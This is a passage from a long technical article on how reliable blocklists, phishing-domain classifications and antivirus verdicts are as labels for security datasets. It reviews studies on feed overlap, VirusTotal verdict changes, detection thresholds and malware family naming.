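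The 86 days are also suspicious because they are far too short. SIDN Labs' *Applying the COMAR classifier to 35k unique phishing URLs* describes a run of COMAR on phishing domains from the first half of 2021, with age also measured from registration to listing. About 57% of the compromised domains were at least six years old when listed.

The hacked domains that Maroofi and colleagues gathered allow a rough check on Lim and colleagues' "compromised" group. Only 12% of those hacked domains had been hacked in their first three months, so at least 88% of truly compromised domains should reach a blocklist after day 86. Only half of the "compromised" group did, so by this estimate at most 57% of the group (0.5/0.88) was really compromised. The rest would be attackers' domains that met none of the four conditions. The sample of hacked sites may not be typical of phishing, but the domain endings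 also suggest that the group includes attackers' domains. More than half of the "compromised" domains that imitated Ozon, a Russian online shop, ended in .tk, where registration was free until early 2023.

The rules can also mislabel a hacked legitimate site as maliciously registered, for example if a Polish bakery's domain contains no English word. Lim and colleagues checked 1,000 domains from the malicious group by hand, but 72.3% had no archived copies, which would also be true of many small businesses' sites. They report no similar check of the "compromised" group.

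Their third time measure runs from detection to the last time the domain appeared in its registry's zone file, the list of active domains under an ending such as .com. They report that phishing domains remained reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection. This measures how long the name existed. The phishing page may have disappeared within hours, and a hacked shop's name should stay in the file for years after the clean-up.

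The 11.5-day average is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Domains with brand names lasted 19.9 days on average and random-looking ones 14.8, and together they make up 64% of the collection. For the overall average to be 11.5, the remaining domains would have to last only about half a day on average. The zone files may cover some groups better than others, but the 11.5 days is best treated as a rough figure.

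### Why the studies disagree about the share of hacked sites

In the year to April 2026, the Cybercrime Information Center counted 3,103,438 phishing domains, of which 2,295,824 (74%, down from 77% the year before) were maliciously registered. Interisle considers a domain maliciously registered if it reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration, has a telltale name, or shows signs of common control with others, such as registration in a batch. Strutt and Piscitello explain that they consider any other phishing domain compromised. An attacker's domain with a plain name that sat unused for four months would probably be counted as compromised.

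Mashood and Nabeel use the opposite default. They count a domain as compromised only if it ranks among the 500,000 most popular or is at least three years old, and attribute all others to attackers. A two-year-old shop that gets hacked is therefore labelled as an attacker's domain unless it is that popular.

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) aimed to collect a clean sample of domains registered by attackers, not to estimate their share of listed domains. It included only domains that were under 90 days old when listed and that the registrar or registry took down within a month. Of 108,000 domains, 28,000 (26%) passed. Treating the other 74% as compromised would give almost exactly the reverse of Interisle's result.

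| Study | What it counted | Maliciously registered | What happens to unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroofi and colleagues, 2019 data | Phishing domains | 58% | A person decides after a second visit |
| Maroofi and colleagues, 2019 data | Malware domains | 43% | A person decides after a second visit |
| De Silva and colleagues, 2019 data | Malicious websites outside platforms | 34.4% | A trained model decides |
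| SIDN Labs, 2021 data | Phishing domains | 76% | COMAR decides |
| Lim and colleagues, 2021–2024 data | Phishing domains | 66.1% | Counted as compromised |
| Cybercrime Information Center, 2025–2026 data | Phishing domains | 74% | Counted as compromised |
| Mashood and Nabeel, 2026 data | Domains flagged for any threat | 89.3% | Counted as attackers' |

SIDN Labs warns that some blocklists may be better at finding domains with suspicious words in them, which are mostly attackers' own, while others may be better at finding hacked sites. Collections built from different feeds also differ in size. For November 2025, Interisle found 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer feeds, found 28,076.

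The result depends on how a study counts platforms. Maroofi and colleagues exclude them, and Interisle counts a platform's domain once, however many phishing sites it holds. De Silva and colleagues count every malicious site and found that 81.7% were on domains the attackers didn't own, including platforms' domains.

The best current estimate seems to be that about three quarters of phishing domains are maliciously registered. COMAR and Interisle's rules give nearly the same figure, even though COMAR doesn't automatically count unclear cases as compromised. The two methods share some clues, such as age and wording, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The estimate also doesn't apply to a dataset with one row per page, where a single platform can fill thousands of rows. If such a dataset resembled De Silva and colleagues' collection, extending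 each "malicious" label to the whole domain would mean labelling a domain the attacker doesn't own as malicious in about four rows out of five.

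## What happens to errors when feeds are combined?

A dataset builder who doubts a single feed can add others. Together, the feeds should cover more threats than any one of them if they list different ones. An entry that appears in several feeds should also be more reliable than one that appears only once, provided the feeds were compiled independently.

### Counting votes

The loosest rule for combining feeds is to accept anything that at least one source lists. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and searches for others in the same campaign. The system found 77,391 new addresses, and the paper counts 80.5% of them as confirmed because at least one of VirusTotal's 90 engines later flagged each one. This rule misses few phishing addresses, but it includes every engine's false positives. If each of 90 engines wrongly flagged one harmless address in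 a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, the rule would mislabel 8.6% of harmless addresses.

A stricter rule requires several sources to agree. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a detector that stores a separate row for each feed that lists an item, so that the number of feeds serves as corroboration. How much corroboration it provides depends on whether the feeds make their mistakes independently. Suppose three independent feeds each wrongly list 1% of harmless sites. The chance that two or more of them list the same harmless site is

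3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Now suppose that the second feed copies the first. Every mistake in the first feed then gets two votes, and the two-feed rule accepts 1% of harmless sites, more than thirty times as many. For a million harmless sites, the results are:

| | Wrongly listed by at least one feed | Wrongly listed by at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent feeds | 29,701 | 298 |
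| One feed copies another | 19,900 | 10,000 |

Copying makes the loose rule slightly more accurate, because there are fewer separate sources of error, but it badly weakens the strict rule. If the second feed repeats the first feed's verdict on a tenth of sites and assesses the rest independently, the strict rule accepts about 0.13% of harmless sites, four times the rate for independent feeds. The arithmetic is the same whether the original mistake was accidental or planted by an attacker.

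### How much do feeds overlap?

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They grouped the IP feeds by threat and calculated the share of entries in each group that appeared in only one feed. The share was 73% for addresses that scan the internet for vulnerable machines, 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords, and over 97% in each of the other four groups, which included spam and malware servers. In six of the eight hash feeds, more than 95% of the entries appeared in no other feed.

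Although the scanning feeds had little in common, together they still missed most of the scanners that Li and colleagues observed. The researchers used a network telescope, a block of some 16 million mostly unused IP addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. In three months it recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. The feeds listed only about 10% of the scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

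When each feed covers such a small part of the problem, two carefully maintained feeds will rarely list the same address. Appearing in only one feed is therefore no reason to suspect an entry, and a dataset builder who requires two feeds will discard nearly all entries. In the four groups with the least overlap, this rule would discard over 97% of the entries, including most of the correct ones.

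Expensive feeds don't overlap much more. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading commercial vendors, obtained through a customer. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Over five months the two vendors had 44 entries in common, or 13% of the smaller vendor's list and 1.3% of the larger one's. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but even for those groups the average overlap ranged from 2.5% for file hashes to 4.0% for domains. The highest overlap for any one group was 21%, for IP addresses.

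Bouwman and colleagues matched entries generously, treating them as valid for 360 days, but they left out one vendor's bulk feed. Including it might have raised the overlap. When both vendors listed the same entry, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this rests on the same 44 entries.

More recent comparisons also found little overlap between feeds. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three domain blocklists with real internet traffic from June 2025. The traffic included 236 domain names from a malware list kept by a university in Toulouse. Only 27 of these were also on a much larger general list, and none were on the third list, which covers phishing and scams. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat reports from social media. Between 83.0% and 99.6% of its findings were missing from each of six public feeds. Some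 of those findings were presumably new threats and others mistaken posts, but absence from a feed doesn't distinguish the two.

Phishing feeds seem to overlap more. Lim and colleagues, whose collection of phishing domains the previous section discussed, drew on seven feeds. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's feed supplied 697,237 domains, and the other six had a combined 176,400 entries. The seven feeds together contained 765,910 different domains, so the six smaller feeds added only 68,673. The remaining 61% of their entries repeated a domain from the largest feed or from one another.

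The order in which feeds list a domain could help show which feeds copy from others. Lim and colleagues report that the Anti-Phishing Working Group was consistently first. Most of the other feeds were a median of two to four days behind, and one, Phishunt, was 931 days behind. But they collected the Working Group's feed from July 2021 and the others only from the end of May 2024. If two feeds both listed a domain in early 2022 and it was still on the second feed in 2024, the second would appear more than two years late. A fair comparison would include only domains that first appeared after all seven collections had started.

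In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared threat reports during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the community added domains to its blocklist, existing abuse-detection services had already flagged 58.4% of them. The services had flagged only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19, so a larger share of the community's listings was new when it concentrated on a new subject.

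Some open feeds overlap heavily. Bouwman and colleagues chose four for their comparison partly because other feeds often reuse their entries. Among those four, 78% of AlienVault's addresses also appeared in CINSscore, and 83% of CINSscore's appeared in AlienVault. In a collection that mixes such feeds with independent ones, a rule that requires an entry to appear in two feeds mostly selects entries from the overlapping feeds. If they overlap because of copying, the rule favours the entries whose second listing adds the least evidence that they are correct.

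It is hard to prove from the lists alone that one feed copied another. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in Dangerrulez, a small password-guessing feed, were also in Badips SSH, a much larger one. Badips SSH had listed 88% of the shared addresses first, which is consistent with Dangerrulez copying from it. But Dangerrulez can't have copied the other 12% from Badips SSH, and both feeds may have recorded the same busy attackers independently.

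### Entries without a reason or a date

Two feeds can also list the same item for different reasons. Suppose one feed lists a hosting company's IP address because a customer ran a phishing page there, and another lists it because a different customer distributed malware. A merged list shows two reports against the address, although they concern different sites. Li and colleagues found many entries with no explanation beyond "malicious" or "suspicious". Services that gather reports from many contributors often don't pass on how each contributor collected them.

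Li and colleagues looked for obvious mistakes in the 47 IP feeds by checking for addresses that should not be listed. Twenty-one feeds contained addresses belonging to very popular sites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Thirty-three contained at least one address that no internet traffic could have reached in the week before its listing, and in thirteen feeds more than 1% of new entries were unreachable in this way. In one spam feed the share was 79%, probably on purpose, because some spam lists include unused address ranges that criminals control. These checks set only an upper limit on accuracy, since a feed could pass them all and still list thousands of small, harmless sites.

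Old entries cause further errors because an IP address can pass to a new customer, whereas a file's hash always refers to the same contents. Feeds differ in how long they keep an entry. One feed in the study kept entries for 90 days and another for 30, while some only announce new entries and let the user decide when to drop them. In three of the malware feeds, more than 40% of the entries were already there two years earlier. According to the security company Cyware, the ThreatFox feed began removing entries older than six months in May 2025, partly because cloud addresses are reassigned.

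A merged database can make an old entry look new. In Li and colleagues' data, 64% of the addresses in one password-guessing feed appeared seven times because the feed republished everything it had ever listed at the end of each month. A program that treated each appearance as a new attack would record seven attacks where there may have been one. The detector in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* handles old entries better. When an entry disappears from its feed, the system marks it inactive but keeps it, so a user can tell whether a site is on a blocklist now or used to be.

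### Phishing pages made for a test

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, tested VirusTotal's verdicts on web addresses with 38 phishing pages of their own. Half imitated PayPal's login page and half that of the IRS, the US tax agency. The pages for each brand were identical, used no cloaking, and stood on new domains with long random names. Two pages served as a baseline, and the other 36 followed this schedule:

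| Week | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put the page online and started requesting VirusTotal scans, which they repeated twice a week throughout |
| 2 | Submitted the address directly to one vendor's own scanner |
| 3 | Replaced the phishing page with a blank one |
| 4 | Submitted the address to the same vendor again |

At the time, VirusTotal sent web addresses to 68 vendors. Only 15 of their engines flagged any of the 36 pages in the first two weeks, while the phishing content was online. The best three, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet, flagged 26. The engines did much better on pages imitating PayPal, a common target, than on those imitating the IRS. No engine flagged any IRS page in the first week.

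The researchers looked up VirusTotal's records every hour and found that results arrived late. After Monday's scan request, the records showed no malicious verdicts. Monday's verdicts appeared only when the researchers requested another scan on Thursday. VirusTotal evidently collected a vendor's finished results only when someone requested a new scan. The researchers requested one scan for each of the two baseline pages, and the records showed no malicious verdict for the next four weeks. A dataset builder who scanned each address once and looked up the result later would have labelled both pages benign. VirusTotal may have changed this since 2019, but a second request is an easy precaution.

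VirusTotal's records also disagreed with the vendors' own scanners. When the researchers submitted pages directly to vendors, eight vendors, including Google Safe Browsing, each flagged a page that their own engine on VirusTotal had called benign. By the next check, only Netcraft's verdict on VirusTotal had changed to match. In a follow-up test, Netcraft, Forcepoint and Fortinet each immediately flagged a new PayPal page on their own scanners, but VirusTotal still reported all three pages as benign after two scans. Peng and colleagues suspect that VirusTotal runs reduced versions of some products. A "benign" from a vendor's engine on VirusTotal is therefore weaker evidence than a "benign" from the vendor's own scanner.

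The pages went blank in the third week, but the number of malicious verdicts did not fall over several more scans. Avira's engine withdrew all its flags on the PayPal pages, then restored them at the next scan. Fortinet's engine withdrew one flag. Two other engines had started withdrawing flags a week earlier, while the phishing pages were still up, so they weren't necessarily responding to the removal. Over the four weeks, an average of 16.6 engines flagged each PayPal page at some point. A crawler that visited in the fourth week would have saved an empty page with more than enough malicious verdicts to pass any usual threshold for web addresses. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent this error when the engines agree in flagging a page that has been removed.

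Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet flagged the same 26 pages, and Malwarebytes, BitDefender and ESET flagged the same 15. Two engines that each picked 14 of the 18 PayPal pages and 12 of the 18 IRS pages at random would choose the same 26 about once in 57 million tries. Peng and colleagues suggest that some vendors copy each other's blocklists.

Nine engines each flagged exactly 14 of the 18 PayPal pages. This can't be a coincidence, but copying isn't the only other explanation. Since the pages were identical, perhaps something kept the other four from reaching the engines, or kept the results from reaching the researchers. The paper's figures suggest that some data may be missing. It reports that at least ten engines flagged every PayPal page in the first week, which would take at least 180 flags, but its table for the first two weeks contains only 149.

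The IRS pages are better evidence that vendors share information. Engines began to flag them only after the researchers had submitted each page to a single vendor, and by the end an average of 13.5 engines had flagged each one. The baseline IRS page, which the researchers did not submit to any vendor, got 30 visits in four weeks, compared with an average of 335 for the submitted pages. Peng and colleagues think that one vendor's flag prompts others to examine a page. The later engines may well have run their own checks, but the first flag prompted those checks, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

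Engines can also miss the same things. When the researchers changed how they built a PayPal page without changing its appearance, the average number of flags fell from 12.1 to 4.5 with one method and to 2 with another. They tried only two pages per method, but the drop suggests that many engines rely on similar clues, so they may all call a page benign because of the same weakness.

### Verdicts on a billion addresses

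In *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.58 billion web addresses that at least one VirusTotal engine had flagged between July 2019 and January 2022. To judge the engines, they also assembled about 23,700 addresses with manually checked labels, mostly phishing pages and sites that distribute malware.

Many of VirusTotal's engines are specialists. Of the up to 95 engines in the study, 51% detected none of the phishing addresses and 40% detected none of the malware addresses. A rule that requires five flags from 90 engines is therefore stricter for phishing pages than it appears, because the flags must come from only about half of the engines.

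The best engines reached their highest accuracy about five days after an address first appeared on VirusTotal, and Choo and colleagues recommend collecting labels then. However, they kept only addresses whose content stayed the same for 30 days. Such phishing pages are unusual, since Lee and colleagues measured a median life of under six hours. For ordinary phishing, a dataset builder would have to save the page immediately and add the verdicts later. Waiting can also introduce errors, because some engines withdraw correct flags. The accuracy of CRDF, one of the best engines on phishing, peaked early and then declined. Other engines never update their verdicts, and Choo and colleagues found two that still flagged a domain after it had ceased to exist.

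Engines that agree an address is bad often disagree about why. Three quarters of the phishing addresses received at least three different descriptions, such as "phishing", "malware" and "suspicious", compared with a quarter of the malware addresses. Only 45% of the descriptions of phishing addresses were "phishing". Part of this disagreement is vague wording, but someone building a dataset of phishing pages can't assume that five engines that flagged an address all classified it as phishing.

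The engines were also less independent on phishing. Of the engines that detect phishing addresses, 27% agreed closely with another engine on which addresses to flag, compared with 5% of those that detect malware. Only 3% of each group also agreed closely on how to describe the addresses. Choo and colleagues argue that engines with the same verdicts but different descriptions may be inspecting pages separately. That is plausible, but an engine could also copy an address from someone else's list and attach its own description.

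To see which engines might be following others, researchers calculated how well one engine's past verdicts predict another's next one. The method detected a publicly known link between CLEAN MX and PhishTank. CLEAN MX submits many addresses to PhishTank and consults its decisions. The researchers also found that Webroot always flagged phishing addresses before alphaMountain.ai when both detected them. Neither result proves copying, because a fast engine's verdicts will predict a slow one's even if the two work independently.

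Choo and colleagues advise a higher threshold for phishing and less weight for engines that tend to agree. They tested the value of weighting on a related task, deciding whether a malicious address is used for phishing or for malware:

| Method | Accuracy on phishing | Accuracy on malware |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the engines | 81.7% | 70.1% |
| Classifier trained on the engines' verdicts | 94.0% | 90.2% |
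| The same, with similar engines grouped together | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| Grouping plus facts about the address, hosting and registration | 97.5% | 96.3% |

Majority voting recognised only 20% of the malware addresses. Most of the improvement over majority voting came from learning how much to trust each engine, and grouping similar engines added another 1.5 to 4 points. Because every address in the test was malicious, the results don't show how many harmless sites the weighting would keep from being mislabelled.

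### When a team's own report comes back

A team can even mistake its own report for confirmation from someone else. Ankit Kumar Honey leads the GitHub team that warns developers about malicious software packages, which imports reports from a public repository to which many organisations contribute. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026), he warns that anyone who both contributes to such a collection and imports from it will eventually receive their own findings with another party's timestamp, because combining the reports removes the record of who found what first. A careless importer then counts the same discovery twice. Honey doesn't say how often this happens.

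Research on phishing detectors faces the same risk. *PhishLang* (2024) tested how well browser tools and blocklists recognised the phishing pages its detector had found, and reported the ones they missed. The tools' and blocklists' detection rates then rose considerably. Because the later detections were partly a result of those reports, they aren't independent evidence that the detector was right. To get such evidence, researchers have to record the other tools' verdicts before reporting anything.

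Counting a copied listing as independent evidence can cause a large error. Suppose that 1% of the sites examined are malicious, and that a feed lists 60% of the malicious sites and 1% of the harmless ones. A site on that feed has a 38% probability of being malicious. A listing on a second, independent feed of the same quality would raise the probability to 97%. If the second feed only copied the first, the probability stays at 38%, and a team that treats the two listings as independent will overestimate it at 97%.

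Honey's solution is to compute a fingerprint, a short identifying code, for every report the team contributes, and to discard incoming reports that match. This removes copies of the team's own reports, but it can't detect whether two outside contributors copied from each other. Detecting that would require the feeds to include each entry's original source.

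## How far can antivirus verdicts be trusted as labels for files?

Because a file, unlike a phishing page, never changes, a dataset builder can look up its antivirus verdicts years later and know they apply to the same content. But the verdicts can differ from one day to the next.

Suppose someone uploads a new password stealer to VirusTotal on a Monday. Most engines report it as benign because they don't yet have a signature, a pattern that identifies known malware, for it. One engine flags it under a generic name such as "suspicious". By Thursday, two vendors have analysed the file and added signatures. Others follow over the next few weeks, some because they noticed the earlier verdicts. An engine can also switch its verdict on a harmless program from malicious to benign, when the vendor learns of a false alarm and withdraws the flag. Each switch by one engine is called a verdict change,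 and a few of them can reverse the label that a threshold rule gives the file.

### A year of daily scans

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked 14,423 Windows program files that VirusTotal first received on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged as malicious by at least one engine that day, and the rest by none. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days. Over that period, the verdicts of the 65 engines they analysed changed 2.57 million times.

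Most of the changes (68%) were part of a glitch in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Two thirds of changes followed an update to the engine. About 3% probably arose because VirusTotal was running old and new copies of an engine side by side. Zhu and colleagues could not explain another 15%, in which the same version of an engine with the same update date gave different verdicts on consecutive days.

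Builders often wait for the verdicts to settle, but individual engines' verdicts hardly settle at all. By day 50, only 9% of the files had reached a point after which no engine changed its verdict again during the study. The label from a threshold rule is much steadier, because one engine's new flag often offsets another's withdrawal:

| Threshold | Files whose label changed at least once |
|---|---|
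| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| Any from 2 to 31 | Under 10% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

At a threshold of 1, where a single engine's flag is enough to label a file malicious, a glitch in any engine changes the label of an otherwise clean file. At a threshold of 40 or 50, many malicious files have close to that many flags, so small changes in the count switch their labels back and forth. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 research papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, more than half (50) used a threshold of 1. All but 11 of the 115 used only one scan of each file.

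A steady label can still be wrong. To measure accuracy, the researchers needed files that they knew to be malicious or harmless but that were new to the engines. They made 120 malicious files by obfuscating four known pieces of ransomware (scrambling the code to make it hard to analyse). They also made 236 harmless files, including 80 made by obfuscating two ordinary programs with the same tools. When they tested the ransomware alongside the ordinary harmless files, thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well.

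The obfuscated harmless files were much harder to label correctly. About three quarters of the engines flagged some of them, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Only thresholds between about 45 and 55 kept precision above 95% while catching half of the ransomware. Two harmless programs and four pieces of ransomware are too few to establish exact numbers, but the problem is real, since companies also obfuscate legitimate software to protect it from copying.

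In this test, 24 of 36 vendors had a better balance of precision and recall on VirusTotal than with their desktop products. Their VirusTotal engines generally caught more malware but raised more false alarms. Peng and colleagues found the opposite for phishing addresses, so their warning about missed detections doesn't apply to Windows files.

### Engines that vote together

Engines are not fully independent on files either. Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' daily verdicts and found that 16 engines fell into five groups, with almost the same verdicts within each group. The largest group was GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines in this group had nearly identical sequences of verdicts on 98% of the files.

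Agreement on harmless files means little, because most engines call them benign. But even if two of the six engines in this group disagreed only on files flagged on the first day, which made up half of the total, they would still match on about 96% of those files. If all six engines made the same mistake and flagged a harmless file, the file would pass a threshold of five flags.

Some of the groups have an obvious explanation. AVG and Avast, for instance, merged in 2016. EMBER2024's rule requiring five engines with no known ties would guard against counting those two as separate votes. It might not help with Microsoft and Cyren, whose verdicts closely matched those of McAfee's two engines even though the three companies are separate. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating votes within such groups as redundant and giving them less weight.

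AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often changed a verdict within a week after many other engines had made the same change. As with web addresses, this doesn't prove copying. In a smaller study of 2,071 Android apps, the same four engines tended to change before others did, so a list of leaders and followers for Windows files would be misleading for Android.

Choosing a few reputable engines doesn't solve the problem either. Earlier research lists AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec as trusted engines, but each of them flagged most of the obfuscated harmless programs.

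### Three thresholds at two dates

Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, followed two sets of 100 Android apps from July to November 2019, after establishing by manual analysis which apps were malicious. Two of the malicious apps show how a label can depend on both the threshold and the date:

| | 27 September | 8 November |
|---|---|---|
| **First app: number of flags** | 6 | 1 |
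| Label at a threshold of 1 | Malicious | Malicious |
| Label at a threshold of 5 | Malicious | Benign |
| Label at a threshold of 10 | Benign | Benign |
| **Second app: number of flags** | 8 | 11 |
| Label at a threshold of 1 | Malicious | Malicious |
| Label at a threshold of 5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| Label at a threshold of 10 | Benign | Malicious |

The first app lost most of its flags between September and November because four engines that had flagged it were missing from the later report and a fifth, Cyren, had withdrawn its flag. Salem found no reason for the omissions. A threshold rule treats a missing engine like one that found nothing, so a careful dataset builder would also record which engines returned a result.

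The newer of the two sets contained ten malicious apps. A threshold of 5 correctly labeled eight of them in September and six in November, while a threshold of 10 correctly labeled three and then four. Ten apps are too few to estimate reliably how fast labels change, but these results show that the number labeled correctly can fall at one threshold and rise at another over the same six weeks.

The best threshold also depends on the age of the malware. Malicious apps in the older set typically had 15 to 20 flags, compared with about seven in the newer one. A threshold of 10 would work well on the older apps but miss most of the newer ones. Thresholds from 3 to 6 did best across both sets. Salem recommends choosing the threshold again before each round of labelling, by testing it on hand-analysed apps. This is sound advice, but it takes a lot of work because those apps must include recent malware,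 or the threshold will come out too high.

VirusTotal's BitDefender engine flagged none of the malicious apps in either set, although BitDefender's own Android app caught 56.5% of those in the older set and 20% of those in the newer one. The engine's version number suggested that VirusTotal was running a BitDefender product made for Windows.

A much larger comparison comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, which describes a dataset of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. For 369,906 apps labelled malicious, they compared the number of flags in an existing database with the number in newer VirusTotal reports. Adding up their yearly figures gives these results:

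| Change in the number of flags | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| More flags | 53% |
| Same number | 30% |
| Fewer flags | 16% |
| Now counted as benign | 0.8% |

Complete reversals were rare, and almost four fifths of them involved apps from 2017 and 2018. But the comparison covers only apps that already had at least four flags, so it can't show how many supposedly benign apps later turned out to be malicious.

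### What a stricter threshold removes

LAMDA's labels count an app as malicious if at least four engines flagged it and as benign if none did. Its builders discarded apps with one to three flags. Haque and colleagues then calculated how many malicious apps would remain at higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Malicious apps left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 369,906 | None |
| 5 | 324,927 | 12% |
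| 7 | 241,690 | 35% |
| 10 | 155,376 | 58% |
| 13 | 111,350 | 70% |

A threshold of 10 removes 214,530 apps. If the builder followed the plain threshold rule and labeled them benign, they would make up a quarter of LAMDA's benign class, and many would be real malware. Discarding them avoids this but removes an especially large share of recent malware from the dataset, because most malicious apps in LAMDA since 2022 have had relatively few flags.

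Discarding the disputed apps can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the malware with ten or more flags but only 70% of the malware with four to nine, and that 42% of the malware is in the first group. Its recall on all the malware would be 80.5%. On a dataset built with a threshold of ten flags, its recall would be 95%, because the test would leave out the malware it misses more often.

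LAMDA gives this argument some support. Haque and colleagues plotted the apps so that those with similar features lay close together. Malware flagged by few engines overlapped heavily with benign apps, and the overlap shrank as the number of flags rose, so malware flagged by many engines seems easier to tell apart from benign apps.

Their detector scores are less clear. They built ten versions of the dataset, each with all the benign apps but only the malware with a given number of flags, from four to thirteen. On apps from the same period as the training data, a LightGBM detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 for malware with four flags and 0.86 for malware with ten. On these scores alone, malware with ten flags seems hardly easier to detect than malware with four.

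But the whole dataset has 44,979 malicious apps with exactly four flags and only 17,335 with exactly ten, while the number of benign apps stays the same. The smaller share of malicious apps tends to lower precision and therefore F1, so F1 could stay steady even if apps with more flags are easier to detect. The smaller number of training examples also complicates the comparison. A better test would train one detector and report its recall separately for each number of flags.

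### Files that no engine flags

Dataset builders usually label a file benign because no antivirus engine flagged it or because an app store accepted it. Neither guarantees that anyone examined the file closely and found it harmless. An engine that lacks a signature for new malware returns the same result as one that correctly clears an ordinary program.

In the year-long study by Zhu and colleagues, 81% of the files with no flags on the first day received at least one later, but this doesn't mean that most of them were malware. Without the glitches, about 73% of the initially clean files stayed clean throughout. The study's figures imply that 251 to 442 of the initially clean files (3% to 6%) had two or more flags on the same day at some point. Some of these were probably new malware, and others were false alarms shared by more than one engine.

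Waiting a few months before labelling a file benign should therefore catch some of the hidden malware, as it did in EMBER2024, but it can't catch malware that the engines keep missing. For example, one of the ten malicious apps in Salem's newer set had no flags on either date.

Acceptance by an app store does not depend on VirusTotal's engines, but it is also weak evidence that an app is benign. LAMDA's apps come from AndroZoo, a research collection of apps crawled from app marketplaces, and at least four engines flagged over a third of them. That share is not the rate in any store, because LAMDA's builders sought out malware. Stores differ in how carefully they check apps, so the store's name would be worth recording with the label.

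A rule that accepts only files with no flags as benign also excludes harmless files that look suspicious. Salem noticed that Tencent's engine flagged every app built with App Inventor, a tool that lets beginners make apps without writing code, so none of those apps could be labeled benign while that engine was in the reports. Most harmless obfuscated programs would be excluded for the same reason. A detector trained on the remaining files could learn that obfuscation means malware, and its test set would contain few harmless obfuscated programs to reveal the mistake.

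### Family names

Many datasets also record a family name for each malicious file, which identifies the group of files derived from the same source code. A wrong family name doesn't affect the "malicious" label, but it can spoil research that depends on families, such as a test of whether a detector recognises files from a family missing from its training data.

Vendors choose their own names, so one family often has several. Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021), in *MOTIF*, counted 968 names for 454 families of Windows malware, including 15 for WannaCry. AVClass, a widely used free program, tries to reduce the labels in a VirusTotal report to a single family name. It removes general words, merges names that it knows to be equivalent, and chooses the name with the most votes. Suppose four engines return these labels:

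| Engine's label | Without general words | After merging names |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan.AgentTesla.A | agenttesla | agenttesla |
| Spyware/Agensla.12 | agensla | agenttesla |
| Backdoor.Remcos | remcos | remcos |
| Malware.Generic | Nothing left | No vote |

AgentTesla wins by two votes to one. If the program didn't treat "agensla" as another name for AgentTesla, three names would have one vote each.

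To find out how often such votes are right, Joyce and colleagues went through thousands of reports that 14 security organisations published between 2016 and the start of 2021. They kept the 644 that contained a detailed technical analysis and named the family of at least one identifiable file. The resulting dataset, MOTIF, has 3,095 Windows files. AVClass gave the right family name for only 46.8% of them, and for 50.6% after the researchers supplied their own list of equivalent names.

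A stricter vote, which required a majority of the engines' family names to agree, was right on 1,178 files, wrong on 719 and undecided on the other 1,198. The published accuracy of 62.1% leaves out the undecided files, as is usual. With them included, the vote was right on 38% of the collection. Better voting could improve these results only up to a point, because 18.6% of the VirusTotal reports didn't contain the right name at all.

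AVClass had done much better in earlier tests, partly because some of those tests used datasets whose family names also came from antivirus votes, so they measured agreement between two ways of counting the same engines' labels. MOTIF is also unusually hard, with many small families and nearly a third of its files from groups that carry out targeted attacks. Without the files from those groups, majority voting was right 68% of the time when it reached a decision.

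Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, made a similar comparison for Android, using a dataset first released as ThreatIntel-Andro. It has 8,172 malicious apps from 187 families, with names taken from 276 published analyses. The researchers tested Kaspersky's own labels and two programs that combine many engines' labels, AVClass's successor *AVClass2* (2020) and the newer *ClarAVy* (2025):

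| Source of the family name | Apps given a name | Names that conflict with the published analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 95.6% | 55.2% |
| AVClass2 | 90.7% | 42.5% |
| ClarAVy | 95.4% | 37.1% |

Even when the two programs agreed on a family name, the name was wrong about three times in ten. Both gave a family name for 7,243 apps. They were both right on 55.7% of these and gave the same wrong name on 25.4%. The programs use many of the same engines' labels, so a mistake in those labels can affect both.

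Some conflicts are milder than others. Both programs often labelled Godfather, a banking trojan, as Cerberus, the older family from which it developed. Kaspersky gave many unrelated families the catch-all name "Agent". Some conflicts may also come from equivalent names that nobody has documented. The published analyses sometimes disagreed too, and Bai and colleagues dropped four apps because they could not resolve the differences.

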